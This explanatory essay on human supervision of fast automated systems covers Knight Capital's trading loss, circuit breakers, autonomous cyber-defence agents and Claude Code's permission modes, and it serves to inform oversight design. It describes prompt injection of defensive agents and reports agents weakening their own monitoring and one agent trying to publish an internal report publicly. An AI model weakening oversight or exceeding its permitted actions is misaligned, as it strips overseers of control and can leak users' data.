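These conditions would be hard to meet in an airliner. In 2018 a test pilot who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems predicted that commercial jets would soon have automatic ground avoidance, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no near-term plans for it. An airliner cannot roll or pull up as sharply as a fighter, so its recovery would have to begin earlier, when the pilots might still be about to act. That would make unwanted activations more likely, and some passengers would not be wearing seat belts.

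## Markets, cyber defence and software agents

A share-trading program can make more than a thousand trades a second, so nobody can review them one by one. Programs that defend computer networks and AI agents that write and run code can also act faster than people can check. A pilot, by contrast, can feel an unwanted automatic manoeuvre and may have time to override it.

How far a person can supervise these systems depends on how much time there is before harm, whether anyone can undo an action, and whether stopping is safe. If people can undo actions, they can review them afterwards. If stopping is safe, the system can pause while a person thinks. If neither is true, people have to set the limits before the system starts.

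### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 and then stop. An old function called Power Peg had used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

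In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own.

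### What the staff saw

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in the account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, so staff had to know the figure. The screen also lagged in heavy trading. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

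The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, presumably because it was the most recent change. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Disconnecting SMARS before diagnosing it would have been much safer. Some customers would have had to wait or trade through another broker, but the losses would have stopped growing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

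The trades were much harder to undo. Knight could sell the unwanted shares only at the price others would pay, and its own orders had distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

If stopping is safe but actions are hard to undo, the system should stop early, without waiting for a person. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. If the positions grew evenly, the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second, and a $100 million limit, loose enough to avoid most false alarms, would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one trading group, but not for SMARS.

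### The rule was already there

The SEC's market access rule, the main rule that could have prevented the loss, was already in force. Adopted in November 2010, it requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the link between financial limits and the sending of orders. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to consider the case carefully. The lessons it listed include having controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

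Knight had also had its own warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

### Fifteen minutes to think

Exchanges can also halt the whole market. The Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, describes market-wide circuit breakers as a way to slow extreme price movements when a steep fall "may exhaust market liquidity", which means that sellers can no longer find enough buyers. They depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. If it closed at 5,000, the thresholds would be:

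| Level | Fall | Index value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The SEC explains that Levels 1 and 2 halt trading only if the index reaches them between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. The exchanges adopted these rules as a trial in 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). The rules remain in use. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation reminded firms of an industry-wide test on 11 April.

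According to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*, the halts cover shares, options and futures together, so traders cannot move their selling to another US exchange. During the pause, people can check whether the fall reflects real news or a faulty program, withdraw mistaken orders and look for buyers. Nobody has to diagnose the problem before the halt begins, whereas Knight's staff were trying to diagnose theirs while their losses grew.

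A halt also has drawbacks. Investors who urgently need to sell cannot, and others may rush to sell as the index's fall approaches 7%. Fifteen minutes may be too short to find out what went wrong.

A market-wide halt would probably not have helped Knight. It takes effect only when the index falls, and Knight was buying some shares about as fast as it was selling others. Each firm therefore also needs its own automatic limits.

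### Which cyber defences can run alone?

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, but network defenders cannot make an attacker pause. Defenders also have less time to respond than they used to. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026.

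Defenders may have only minutes to respond once an intruder is inside a network. The US military communications association AFCEA published a hypothetical example in which an attacker's AI starts spreading through a network within seconds. An overworked analyst takes 20 minutes to assess the alert, and by then the data is gone. In a second version, a commander has authorised an AI agent in advance to isolate any machine that shows signs of the intrusion while keeping core services running 99.9% of the time.

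Those two orders can conflict. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so the agent could exceed that limit by isolating one essential server for an hour. The commander would have to decide beforehand which order takes priority.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point warn that wrong responses can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an attacker. They also point out that many defensive agents learn in simulators that show them the whole network. Real defenders have a partial, noisy and often delayed view, so an agent's confidence in training is a poor guide to how often it will be right in use.

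Checking every action would lose the advantage of speed, they add, but errors build up unnoticed if people check too seldom. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, would divide the work by consequence. A system would act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, but would need a person's approval when the action risks irreversible harm. The Cipher Brief article also distinguishes actions whose effects stay contained from those whose effects can spread.

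The table applies these tests to five possible responses. The last column is a judgement, not Army policy.

| Response | Can defenders undo it? | Harm if the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one internet address for an hour | Yes, the block expires | Usually small | The machine |
| Disconnect one office laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person cannot work | The machine, up to a set number of laptops |
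| Install a software patch | Usually, if someone has tested how to remove it | Other programs may stop working | The machine on isolated systems, otherwise a person |
| Disconnect a server that manages supplies | They can reconnect it but not recover the lost hours | Possibly worse than the intrusion | A person, or a rule written for a specific attack |
| Erase a machine | Only from a backup | Lost data and lost evidence | A person |

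Oktenli also proposes that a system should pause before a high-stakes action and abandon it if approval does not arrive in time. This suits weapons, his main subject, because a commander can often fire later. It works less well for network defence, where doing nothing may be irreversible because nobody can take back stolen data.

A better rule for networks would be for the machine to take a reversible action while a person decides whether to take an irreversible one. For instance, it could disconnect a suspect laptop at once and leave a person to decide whether to erase it. Like a trading halt, this gives people time to think.

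### When should that authority widen?

The US Army is considering whether to give defensive agents more freedom in wartime. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise in which executives from 14 technology companies discussed a crisis set in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested afterwards that the acceptable risk might be higher in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said his staff needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum".

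The exercise was a seminar, not a detailed simulation, so it produced proposals but no evidence that wider authority works. In August 2026 Eubank said that people were still responsible for all risk and that the Army had not "turned any agents loose" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). Sutton (2026), testifying to the House Armed Services Committee, likewise spoke of automating work in lower-risk areas so that specialists could focus on harder tasks.

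The Army's next step is Project Griffin, a pilot programme for which it asked companies to submit designs in August. Under the main requirements listed in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the system should automatically take actions such as isolating machines or blocking traffic when suspicious activity meets set thresholds, and record every action for later review. Pugh expects agents to respond together with a human operator at first and "perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

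*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (2026) separates traditional automation, which carries out actions that people have approved in advance, from agents that choose among several permitted responses. Commanders could therefore widen an agent's authority by lengthening its list of approved actions or by giving it more freedom to choose among them. Lengthening the list is easier to test, because engineers can try each new action separately.

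War makes fast responses more valuable, but it also gives the enemy more reason to trick the agent. An enemy who knows that the agent isolates machines freely under heavy attack can fake such an attack to make it disconnect the Army's own network. A person should therefore decide when to widen the agent's authority, using conditions written in advance as in air defence, and the wider authority should expire unless someone renews it. The limits can also differ by action. For example, using invented numbers, an agent might be allowed to isolate five laptops an hour in peacetime and 500 in wartime, but never the supply server.

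### How an off switch can help the attacker

Project Griffin also requires a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have given. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the two separately. Separate controls let an operator who doubts the agent stop it from doing anything new without removing the blocks that are already keeping an intruder out. A single switch that did both would reopen every route the agent had blocked, including those it was right to block.

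Returning to manual work is also dangerous when there are too many alerts for people to handle. If a network produces 600 alerts an hour and each takes an analyst 20 minutes, the defenders need 200 analysts working at once. An attacker could exploit this by setting off false alarms until someone loses patience and switches the automation off.

Defenders sometimes still have to switch the agent off, because an attacker may take control of it, and a hijacked agent with permission to change firewalls is worse than no agent. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that language models process instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in material that the agent reads. This is called prompt injection.

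When the agent stops, the safest fallback is therefore usually a simpler automatic defence, in which existing blocks stay in place and fixed rules keep working but the agent makes no new decisions. Defenders have to set this up and test it before an attack.

### Giving a software agent permission

AI agents that write software raise the same questions on a smaller scale. An agent of this kind is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and use other programs. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, offers three main ways to supervise one:

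- **Approval of each action:** the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file.
- **Approval by category:** the user allows one type of command to run without asking.
- **Automatic running:** the agent works without asking, and the user can interrupt it.

When a software agent has to ask for approval before it acts, people are supposed to read every request, but they get tired of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent's mistakes can do little harm, but the user has to configure it for each new capability.

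Approving categories reduces the number of requests, but a category can be much broader than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving a category by June 2026. Some 43% had approved a tool such as Python, which runs other programs. Those programs can do almost anything, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere, so these users had in effect approved nearly every action.

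A software agent can run automatically with or without a separate check on its actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI program, the classifier, examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Users can also bypass all permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

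### What the approval figures show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% if only two requests in 1,000 were dangerous.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

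The testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and they missed the other 110. Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have caused many interruptions.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command ran, whereas developers might check more carefully when a command could delete their own work. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, and some real mistakes are harder for both people and classifiers to recognise. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result, although it also published the classifier's failures.

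Its comparison of real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded them.

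In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newer models in auto mode, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the tests give little evidence of how much the classifier added.

When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach. But they suggest that people consider one plan they can understand more carefully than a hundred separate commands.

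Approval is also worth little if the reviewer cannot judge the work. The Cipher Brief article cites an arrangement at Microsoft that the news organisation ProPublica exposed in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government systems, and American "digital escorts" entered the changes, often without understanding them.

### What interruptions show

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%.

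Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions has a simpler explanation. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm. The figures count only the times people intervened, so they leave out cases where someone should have intervened but didn't notice the need.

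An interruption can also come too late, because a command that deletes a database can finish in less than a second. There is plenty of time to stop an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction during the longest turns, about one in a thousand, which lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

### Who sets the level, and where can an agent stop?

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. This is a strong reason not to let a supervised system set its own level of autonomy. Oktenli argues that the check on permission should sit outside the AI model, where an attacker cannot bypass it by manipulating the model. A separate classifier partly meets this condition, but it is also an AI program and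 may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

Auto mode's own fallback is also questionable, because it relies on the weaker reviewer, the user, in the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can make no progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Users who know about the blocked actions may pay more attention than the testers did, but it would probably be safer for the agent to stop until the user has reviewed the plan.

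Stopping a software agent is usually safe, especially if it works on a separate copy of the code and the user can restore earlier versions. It is less safe during some jobs, such as moving customer records between databases, where stopping halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither. The agent should make a backup first and work in small batches so that it can stop safely after each one.

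Agents could also ask for approval less often by asking only about irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models. At that rate, a person who now faces 1,000 requests would face about eight, and might read them. The estimate came from an AI model that often could not see the wider system, so it may have counted some irreversible actions as reversible. A small share of actions can also cause most of the damage. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead, and the classifier blocked it. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.
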